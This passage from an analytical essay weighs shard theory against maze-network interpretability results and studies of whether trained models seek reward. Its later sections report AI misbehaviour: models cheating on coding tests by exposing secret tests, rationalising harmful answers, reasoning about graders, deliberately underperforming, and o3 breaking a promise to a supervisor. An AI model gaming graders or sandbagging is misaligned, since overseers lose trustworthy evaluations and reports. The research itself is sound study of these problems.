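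Turner had described a similar case in his reply to Anthis. He imagined an agent trained on mazes whose exit is somewhere in the right half. He expected one part of the network to favour moving right and, if the exits were red, another part to favour red things. The agent would then go right when it saw nothing red and go to red squares when it saw them, doing both competently. He didn't expect it to learn a single search for the exit that it would run in every situation. On a single-goal account, it should pursue the same thing in both cases.

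### What was already public

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained the network and reported much of its behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the top-right square later ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. When other mice were trained with cheese placed across a larger region, they found randomly placed cheese more often the larger the region was, but they still tended somewhat towards the corner until the region was quite large.

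Anyone who had read that paper could expect a mouse trained with the cheese in a medium-sized region to go sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner had also watched videos of the trained mouse before planning any experiments. The team then picked the 5 × 5 network, one of fifteen, partly because it showed goal misgeneralisation. The mouse's mixed behaviour fits Turner's informal prediction, but this match is a retrodiction and deserves little weight.

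Nobody had published which features of a maze decide the mouse's choice, or how the network represents the cheese. Turner proposed one behavioural test before the project began. With the usual discount on later reward, cheese d steps away is worth

10 · γᵈ

where γ is again slightly below 1. For an agent that maximises this quantity, only the number of steps matters. Cheese twelve steps away is worth the same whether it is at the end of a long corridor or just behind a wall. Turner reasoned that cheese which looks close resembles the situations in which the mouse had collected cheese before, and should therefore attract it more. He predicted that straight-line distance would affect the choice even after accounting for the number of steps.

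### The questionnaire

Shortly before publishing the results in March 2023, Turner posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* under the name TurnTrout, inviting readers to record their own predictions. He said each team member had written down predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight. He promised to share the results whether or not they supported his hunches.

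In the question most relevant to shard theory, readers had to divide 100 per cent among three descriptions of the network. Four readers gave at least some numbers.

| Reader | One objective that it plans for | Several goals, each active in some contexts | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| C | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

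Reader D mentioned recent work on a related network and may have answered after the results came out. None of the others gave the single objective more than a 10 per cent chance, and a fifth reader wrote that it would be surprising. These readers were not a random sample, but their answers suggest that few people familiar with such networks expected a single objective. Evidence against a single objective therefore does little to favour shard theory over what they already believed.

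Readers also estimated the probability that the team would "conclude" that the network contained at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Most answers were between 60 and 70 per cent. Reader C declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". The objection was reasonable, because the team testing the theory would also decide the answer.

The team does not seem to have graded the answers, but its results allow a rough score on one question. Turner had asked how much the team could reduce cheese-seeking by editing the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs) without making the mouse much worse at reaching the corner. One edit cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, a fall of about 96 per cent. By that measure, the team achieved a reduction of at least 90 per cent, which also meets the 50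 and 70 per cent levels, but not 99 per cent.

Reader C had given these four outcomes probabilities of 92, 85, 70 and 55 per cent, and reader B had given 85, 80, 66 and 60. A standard way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Reader C scores 0.11 and reader B 0.13. Both did well, but the four outcomes overlap heavily, and someone could expect the edit to work without believing in shards.

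Reader B also estimated which features of a maze would matter once the others were taken into account. That reader put the probability at 90 per cent for the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right corner, and at 70 per cent for the straight-line distance between the mouse's decision point and the cheese, the effect Turner had proposed. The fifth reader guessed that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter and distance through the maze would not. This reader had talked to the team and warned that the answers might be "a bit spoiled", but gave a reason that didn't use shard theory, which was that a convolutional network would most easily learn one rule for approaching nearby cheese and apply it everywhere.

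Turner also promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective, which does not seem to have appeared. Some of his private forecasts did appear with the results. Early in the project he gave a 60 per cent chance that adding or subtracting activations could quickly change a language model's values, and later work on language models has largely supported this. But he had already seen the technique work on a few mazes when he made the forecast, and it concerns a method of control more than how values form. For the team's most striking result, in which changing one number redirected the mouse, he admitted that he had been too excited to write down a prediction first.

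One reader suggested a better format, in which the team would have written what it expected if a particular assumption of shard theory held and what it expected if the assumption failed. The reader pointed out that with only a list of predictions, people can explain away a wrong one and keep their favorite assumptions. The questionnaire's questions were about what would happen in the network, and almost none were about what shard theory in particular implied would happen.

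### Which mazes led to the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse has nothing to choose between. The team therefore looked at mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of an outcome from several factors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A negative coefficient b means the outcome becomes less likely as its factor increases. The team fitted the equation to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Turner reported in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* that four factors together predicted with 83.3 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been right 69.1 per cent of the time.

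The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was −0.623. If a mouse has a 69 per cent chance of taking the cheese, increasing that distance by one unit on the regression's scale lowers the chance to about 55 per cent. Turner had proposed this effect in advance, and he presented it as one of the main findings.

The fourth factor, the decision square's distance from the top-right region, had the opposite effect from the one Turner predicted. Turner had expected the mouse to be less interested in cheese when this distance was large, because such squares are less like the places where it had found cheese in training. Instead the coefficient was +1.326, and the team wrote that they were confused by it. A reader suggested that when the corner is far away, going there takes more steps, so the cheese is the easier option. Another reader warned that when factors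 are closely correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading.

In response to the warning, the team redid the analysis, which appears in full in a later paper with almost the same title, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). From 10,000 new mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. They tested eleven factors one at a time, and only six predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". The puzzling fourth factor was not among the six, and the team concluded that its positive coefficient had been a statistical artefact. The other three of the original four factors together predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy.

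| Factor | First coefficient | Coefficient in reanalysis | Accuracy without this factor | Networks with a negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | −2.786 | −1.405 | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −1.084 | −0.577 | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | −0.623 | −0.516 | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |
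| Straight-line distance, decision square to top-right region | +1.326 | dropped | – | – |

The effect that Turner had proposed in advance is the weakest of the three that survived. Leaving it out costs 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, and in a second batch of 10,000 mazes it cost nothing at all. Part of the difficulty is that the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. This makes the variance of each coefficient about

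1 / (1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65

times as large as it would be if they were unrelated. The data therefore can't easily show which of the two distances matters.

Mini and colleagues also checked networks trained with other cheese regions, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was zero in three of the thirteen networks and positive in one. It was most strongly negative in the 5 × 5 network, the one the team had chosen to study. The paper is also inconsistent about this factor's sign. The text says that the sign never changed in the regressions on all six useful factors, yet the average coefficient printed for those regressions is +0.523.

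Turner later said he would no longer make this effect a headline result, and the team described their belief in it as weak. The paper's main text is less cautious and says the finding "indicates" that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

Even a firm result would have had another explanation. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring parts of the image. Halfway through this network, a pixel in the corner can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in each channel (a grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the maze). Such a network could easily respond more to things that look close, whatever rewards it was trained on. An effect of straight-line distance would therefore be good evidence against an ideal agent that counts only steps, but not against the fifth reader's explanation.

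The strongest factor, how close the cheese was to the top-right corner, supports shard theory better. The mouse was far more likely to take cheese near that corner, where it had always found cheese in training. In one maze it made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, while in another it ignored cheese near the start that was two squares off its route. This is the kind of behavior "context-triggered" should describe, and the effect appeared in all thirteen networks. However, Turner's team had noticed the pattern in videos before they measured it, and several readers predicted it from the ordinary idea that networks work best on cases like their training data.

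The mouse also did things that fit neither goal. In some mazes it went past the cheese and then settled well below the top-right region. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, because they were looking for a cheese-shard and a corner-shard. They later decided the network had more than two shards. That may be right, but the theory didn't limit how many shards they could add.

### Editing the network while it runs

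The team next tried to change the mouse's behaviour without retraining the network. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and recorded the activations halfway through its layers. They called the difference the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from the activations at every step.

A toy network with two activations, using invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose the first activation favours the route to the cheese, the second favours the route to the corner, and the probability of choosing the cheese is

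1 / (1 + e^−(first − second))

1. At the start of the maze, the activations are (4, 1) with cheese and (−1, 1) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (5, 0).
2. At the decision square, with the cheese visible, the activations are (2.5, 1). The probability of choosing the cheese is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82.
3. Subtracting the cheese vector gives (−2.5, 1), and the probability falls to 1 / (1 + e^3.5) ≈ 0.03.

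The real vector has 32,768 numbers, and the team calculated a separate one for each maze. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse went towards the corner instead and otherwise behaved much as before. When the team added random numbers of similar size, the mouse's movements became incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

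This looks like the result that Millidge's version of shard theory requires, where switching off one circuit removes one behaviour and leaves the rest. But the team first interpreted the vector as measuring how motivated the network was to find cheese, and that was wrong. If it were right, adding the vector should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Adding it raises the probability from 0.82 to more than 0.99 in the toy network, but it did almost nothing in the real one.

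Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the rest of the network. Adding it would do little, because the network already registers the cheese. On this view, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. As predicted, the team found that vectors transferred only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In several mazes, the mouse with the vector subtracted behaved exactly as if someone had removed the cheese. In a few it did not, so this explanation is incomplete.

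The cheese vector is weak evidence for a separable value, because painting over the cheese in the picture would also stop the mouse from seeking it without changing its other behaviour. Jacob Hilton and colleagues had already used small edits to stop a network from detecting objects in CoinRun, a platform game. Such edits show that a network can represent an object separately from its other knowledge, but an agent with a single goal would also ignore cheese it couldn't detect.

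### Moving the target

The team's other main edit changed a single activation. Grietzer had looked through the 128 channels at the same layer and found one, channel 55, with positive values where the cheese was. He and Turner found eleven such channels in all. When they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze.

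The edits did not always bring the mouse to the target. Mini and colleagues measured success by the typical probability of each correct move on the direct route there. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These figures apply to single moves, not whole routes. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would make ten correct moves in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, although it could still reach the target after a wrong turn. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

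Targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. One reader had predicted, with 75 per cent confidence, that the team could not easily send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes, and had set the threshold for success at one in three. Turner estimated offhand that the edit would work about half the time for the top left and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right, but the team hadn't measured either rate.

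The team replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a different maze to check what the channels contained. If they carried only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. But the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in a different place, the move changed in 40 per cent. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with something else.

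A reader asked why the team called channel 55 part of the network's motivation, when it might simply record where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must consist of simpler parts that are not themselves motivations. Grietzer added that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Such differences would support the idea that shards are made of smaller pieces, but the team described them only informally and did not yet understand how the rest of the network used the channels.

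The result also counts against another view held by shard theorists, Belrose and Pope's rejection of a separate "goal slot". The team could change one number and have the mouse apply much of its maze-solving skill to a new target. The slot worked poorly, though, because the mouse was less able or less willing to reach targets away from its usual route. The network seems to fall between having a fully separate goal and having one that is inseparable from its abilities.

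### A follow-up in empty mazes

In September 2024 a student on an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact published a further study of the same network. The student removed all the walls to see where the mouse would go. Without cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the maze, its direction looked arbitrary. Adding cheese changed the mouse's behaviour near the cheese but hardly at all farther away.

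The student expected the network's internal activity to show the same pattern. Early layers would encode the cheese wherever it was, but later layers would not encode it when the mouse was too far away to respond. To test this, the student trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from each layer's activations whether the maze contained cheese.

The hypothesis was wrong. With access to enough activations, the probes were perfectly accurate at most layers and about 90 per cent accurate at the last one, which produces the action probabilities. A single activation was enough for high accuracy from the third point the student checked onwards. However, the cheese's effect on the later layers was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four squares away along the diagonal.

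A defender of shard theory can accept both results, because a layer may contain information that does not affect the action. But this means a shard that isn't influencing behaviour may still look active inside the network, so finding information about cheese does not show that a cheese-shard is active. The student acknowledged that the study covered one network, used mazes unlike any in its training and did not establish what caused the behaviour. The cheese's local influence also fits the explanation based on convolutional layers.

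### Could one goal explain the mouse?

The team thought that shards described the mouse better than a utility function, but they admitted that a simple and clever function might still work. Such a function can account for the two strongest effects. In one such function, the mouse values cheese at 10 points if it is in the corner, and half a point less for every square between the cheese and the corner. Reaching the corner is worth 4 points, and every step reduces the value of either target by 5 per cent.

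Cheese that is four squares from the corner and four steps from the mouse is worth 8 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 6.5. If the corner is ten steps from the mouse, it is worth 4 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 2.4, so the mouse takes the cheese. In another maze, the cheese is two steps from the mouse but 18 squares from the corner, so it is worth 1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.9. The corner is 20 steps away and worth about 1.4, so the mouse ignores the cheese. This fixed rule produces the same kind of behaviour as the four-square detour and the ignored cheese near the start.

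A shard theorist could object that the rule just writes the context into the goal. The team made a similar point in arguing that a suitable utility function would be a strange mixture of distances and that shards would explain why it had that form. This is a fair argument about which description is more useful. But the effect of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese was supposed to rule out simple functions of this kind, and the evidence for that effect is weak.

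In a comment under the original post, Turner made the broader claim that the experiment refutes very confident versions of the view that training selects goals which maximise reward. Going to the corner region was not enough to earn the reward, because the cheese could be in any of 25 squares there. He argued that if reward took priority over everything else, training should have produced a mouse that always went to the cheese.

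That doesn't follow, because a mouse that heads for the top right and then looks for cheese nearby would also have collected nearly all the reward in training. Selecting for reward could produce either mouse, since they differ only in mazes that neither had met. Another commenter doubted that anybody held the view Turner was attacking, asking, "Does anyone do this?" The experiment does show that "the cheese" or "the corner" is too simple a description of the learned goal, which is a useful warning about how people talk about goal misgeneralisation.

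### A stronger agent or a fairer training set

One critic thought the network was too weak to provide much evidence about capable agents, and that a better one might learn an explicit method of searching for routes and then look more like an agent that only seeks cheese. Turner replied that the network was good at its task, since it reached the cheese in almost every training maze, and he doubted that people would have called it weak before seeing the results. He also thought that a deep convolutional network could hardly represent such a search without considerable changes to its design.

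The critic then proposed testing DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning program that learns a world model and trains its policy on what that model predicts. The critic gave even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes, and a 20 per cent chance that it would do so in more than 99 per cent. Turner expected it to miss the cheese sometimes. He said he would be "somewhat surprised" by a result above 90 per cent and "very surprised" by one above 99, but gave no odds.

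No one seems to have run the experiment, although the critic offered a small bounty for it. It could have helped show how much the mouse's mixed behaviour depends on the training method. It would not have settled the dispute about shards, because a mouse that reached the cheese 95 per cent of the time could have either a single goal or a cheese-shard that is active almost everywhere. Turner said in advance that the result would make little difference to shard theory as applied to language models.

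The critic also objected that the training set was artificial. He argued that the mouse might have learned just to find cheese if the cheese had sometimes appeared in the bottom-right corner as well, or in 25 squares scattered around the maze. Turner disagreed that a small change would be enough, because even the mouse trained with cheese in the top-right 15 × 15 squares, which cover the whole of many mazes, sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. But he thought that scattering the cheese might well produce something closer to a general cheese-shard.

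Results from CoinRun support the critic. Agents trained with the coin in its normal place, at the right-hand end of the level, run to the end and usually ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Mixed goals may therefore disappear quickly when the training data separates the object from its usual location, though agents in the maze remained drawn to the corner for longer.

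*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the maze task to study a more deliberate remedy. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to the corner while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret, so a training method that seeks out high-regret mazes will keep presenting such mazes. The paper finds these methods more robust to goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly drawn mazes. Shard theory can explain this as a change in the mouse's reinforcement history, but a theorist who thinks of training as selection for reward would expect it too.

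*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) later examined planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Unlike the maze network, this one is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. It sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box. When the researchers gave it extra time to compute just before a circle, about 82 per cent of the circles disappeared, which suggests that it had been using them to plan.

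A fairly small network can learn to plan from reward alone if its design allows it. The critic expected this, and it is consistent with Turner's remark about changing the design. Turner had also said that shards can take account of consequences, so planning alone would not count against his view. Because the goal in Sokoban is always to put the boxes on the marked squares, a better test would train a recurrent network on the maze task and see whether it plans for the cheese in every maze or for different targets in different mazes.

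## Whether trained systems come to pursue reward itself

The maze network had no way to represent reward, which never appeared in the images it received. A language model is trained on text about reward before it receives any, and it can often infer from a coding task that a program will grade its answer. If shard theory is right, such a system should mostly pursue the things it was dealing with when it was rewarded, and pursue reward itself much less. This prediction is one of the few parts of the theory to which Turner has assigned probabilities.

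### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner set out the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward over the completed task when it can have only one. For example, it would take the reward for eating pizza and go without the pizza.

The argument starts like the story of the baby and the juice. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen its computations about rubbish, not thoughts about the button, so when it later learns what the button does, it still favours plans that end with rubbish in bins. Turner adds that the robot may realise that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and to neglect the rubbish, so its present values give it a reason not to press it.

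Turner thinks this is why people don't usually "wirehead", or take direct control of their own reward signal. They already care about other things, such as their dogs, and can see that wireheading would make them stop caring about those things.

He considers the objection that the robot might think early on, "If I put this away, I'll get reward." He replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think about putting rubbish away to make the walls blue, and that there is therefore no reason to single out reward. This reply is weak because the walls are blue whatever the robot does, whereas reward depends on its actions. Thinking about reward, unlike thinking about the walls, could therefore help it choose better actions.

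The robot might also press the button by accident, which would make it more likely to press it again. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects. His argument therefore depends on what the agent happens to try. Some textbook methods are guaranteed to find the most rewarding behaviour, because they repeatedly update the value V of every state s by the rule

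V(s) = max over actions of [r + γ · V(next)]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a drug worth 1,000 units of reward and 100 steps away is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 366 units now. An agent with no better option must go and get it. Turner points out that the guarantee doesn't apply to real agents, which learn from the limited range of actions they take; an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

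Lang fully agreed that the details of training determine an agent's behaviour, but in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* he also described how an agent could come to wirehead. It would have to be highly capable, receive a bonus for exploring, think in abstract concepts and know that reinforcement trains it. It would then have to learn where the computer stores its reward, become curious about setting the number high, and be able to do so. Finally, its curiosity would have to crowd out the thought that this would change its goals. Lang found each step reasonable, but all eight are necessary for this outcome, and if each had an independent 80 per cent chance, they would all happen about 17 per cent of the time.

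Turner also qualified his argument. He expected intelligent agents to have some weaker values concerning reward, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a learned model of the world. Two other qualifications matter for today's systems. He acknowledged that training on many tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in every task, but thoughts about mazes or sonnets only in their own tasks. He also had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

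### The argument from selection

Chan accepts that trained agents don't always pursue reward, but expects training on a wider range of tasks to push them towards it. A simulated mouse that always finds cheese in one corner can earn full reward by going to that corner. If its designers also train it to write sonnets and fix software, going to the corner no longer earns full reward. As the range of tasks grows, fewer stand-ins for reward match it perfectly, and training favours agents that pursue some representation of reward itself. Chan drew this intuition partly from research in which rebalancing the training data was often enough to stop networks from relying on misleading cues.

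Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar argument in a comment under Turner's essay. An agent that chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than one that tries to complete the task, unless the reward matches task completion perfectly, which hardly ever happens. For example, if human raters give higher marks to confident answers, a model that predicts the raters' marks will score higher than one that tries to be accurate.

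Byrnes replied that reward and task completion may match closely in an agent's early experience, so it could come to like completing tasks before the two diverge. If it was intelligent by then, it could avoid situations that would change that preference. Training methods also include pressures besides reward, such as a bias toward simpler networks, which could outweigh a small difference in reward.

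Turner objected to the selection argument. He imagined a gunsmith who knows a little about natural selection and concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because an armed wolf would have a huge advantage. It would, but no series of mutations leads to a rifle. Similarly, showing that reward-seeking would be advantageous doesn't show that training can produce it. Turner also noted that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as a goal.

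He added that many goals fit the same training record, as the maze experiment later illustrated. An agent that wants human approval would so far have behaved identically to one that wants approval until next year and also has an extreme concern for approval in cheese-making, which never came up in training.

Agents often fail to maximise reward even in training. Turner mentioned game-playing programs that die in the games they were trained on. He also imagined a glitch in the strategy game StarCraft that gives a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions. A program would not receive those points unless it happened to perform the sequence.

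The rifle comparison works well for an agent that has no idea of reward, but poorly for a language model that already sometimes thinks about graders. Turner himself noted that selection can work without anyone knowing the mechanism if the trait already varies. The simple training rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a model approaches each task by thinking either about the grader, with probability p, or only about the task. If the two approaches earn average rewards of R₁ and R₀, each update changes the log-odds of thinking about the grader by an average of

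α · p · (1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose thinking about the grader earns a reward of 0.85 and thinking about the task earns 0.80, with a step size of 1. A model that starts by thinking about the grader 2 per cent of the time takes about 1,100 updates to reach 50 per cent, while one that starts at one in a million takes about 20 million updates. Chan's argument is therefore much stronger for models that have read about reward than for the robot in Turner's example.

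### Turner's two probabilities

In the discussion under Chan's post, Turner gave a roughly 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents end up making decisions mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, such as the number stored in the computer or an abstract idea of what their training rewarded. He gave about 60 per cent to the weaker possibility that agents care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake, as he thinks people do. He added that he felt confused about the human case and could easily change his mind.

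Researchers could test the first estimate by offering trained agents many choices between completing a task and getting reward. Suppose Turner's estimate is a 3.5 per cent chance that reward would mainly decide those choices, and a rival theory gives a 50 per cent chance. If reward did mainly decide them, the odds would shift by a factor of about 14 in the rival's favour, while the opposite result would shift them by a factor of only about 1.9 in Turner's.

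The second estimate is much harder to discredit. If the rival gave 90 per cent to reward having some weight, finding that it did would multiply the odds in the rival's favour by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Finding that it had none would multiply the odds in Turner's favour by 0.4/0.1 = 4, but no experiment could establish that. "At least somewhat" has no lower limit, so an agent that gave up one task in a thousand for reward would count. A shard theorist could also describe any such agent as having a reward-shard among its other shards, so the theory is compatible with almost any result. The estimate would be more useful if Turner had set a threshold, such as reward deciding at least a tenth of such choices.

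Turner later said that a published result would prove him wrong about reward optimizers if it met three conditions. Across varied tasks, the system would have to choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

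These conditions make the prediction much easier to check. But the last condition is stricter than the 2022 definition, which concerned only the agent's choices. A model that ignored its user to please an honest grader could meet that definition but fail this condition.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means getting high reward by a route the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. Reward-seeking means choosing actions because the model expects them to produce reward. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests may do so from habit, without considering reward. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

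Frontier models do cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In METR's standard set-up for running models as agents, it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.

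Training can produce this behaviour quickly. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Other copies, first taught a written constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution.

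These results show that rewarding a behaviour strengthens it, which Turner and Chan both expected, but not much about why the models cheat. Turner argues that in almost all the cheating seen so far, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy a task's tests rather than manipulating the reward signal for its own sake. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to produce reward manipulation by training a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat. The model rewrote its own reward function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view, though a model might also leave its reward function alone because it doesn't consider changing it or predicts that someone would notice.

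A model's written reasoning doesn't settle its motive either. Turner notes that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Another experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows how much earlier training can affect the reasons a model gives. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, models first trained on a constitution gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did after the same rewards. But before 92 per cent of these answers, the constitution-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. One described a shiv (an improvised knife) as "just a small weapon". Since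 the models behaved in nearly the same way but gave very different explanations, the explanations are poor evidence of what caused the behaviour.

### Thinking about graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of how its o3 model's reasoning changed during training. They examined versions saved during reinforcement learning for capability, before any safety training. They used "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as speculation about hidden tests.

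Metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and capability. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. In one scenario about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched more often for the program it assumed was grading it.

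The study found very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over the same period. So reasoning about reward can increase without more cheating, and models can also learn to cheat without such reasoning. Metagaming isn't necessarily reward-seeking, because a model could consider what a grader would reward and then not act on it.

Safety training had mixed effects on the model that OpenAI released.

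| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

The large fall in the first row could mean that the model had acquired better motives or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent.

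Evidence from inside models suggests that unwritten reasoning of this kind occurs. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the tests of a model at its release. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning became more common during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This result is the most informative because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. It is what we would expect from the selection argument, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing reward itself or using its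 representation of the grader to work out what the task required.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues a high grade act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards.

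1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In the other version, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each version. The documents described what the grader and the leaders wanted, but never showed an AI acting on it, so the copies had no example to imitate.
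3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each showed the behaviour.

The result is the gap

rate(grader wants it, leaders don't) − rate(leaders want it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the leaders. The method needs the two to have conflicting preferences, because in early attempts, when the documents described only one authority's preference, models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leaders adopted a coding style because it believed European law required it and reasoned that the leaders would want to obey the law. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also have been unreliable, because models sometimes recognised such a statement as a test. One chose what the user wanted because it expected graders to reward that.

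In one experiment, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. A late version of o3, saved near the end of capability training, broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leaders wanted honesty. It did so 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted tasks completed. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Believing that the grader, rather than the leaders, favoured completing tasks therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 in the late version, but only by about 2 in the early one.

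The 9 per cent figure is especially hard to explain if o3 had mainly learned to value finishing tasks. Such a model should have kept breaking its promise, particularly as the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done, but o3 mostly gave up the task. The documents may have drawn attention to honesty in general, since both versions reduced promise-breaking in the early model, but that can't easily explain the large difference between them in the late model, because both discussed honesty. We would expect a reward-seeking agent to change its behaviour when it learns that reward now depends on different behaviour, so this result counts against the claim that trained agents don't usually aim at reward.

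The researchers also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four saved versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. The model's tendency to side with the grader against users, leaders or an invented European law grew during training. Its choices changed much less when the other three conflicted with each other. But on two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase in siding with the grader was small and the evidence was mixed.

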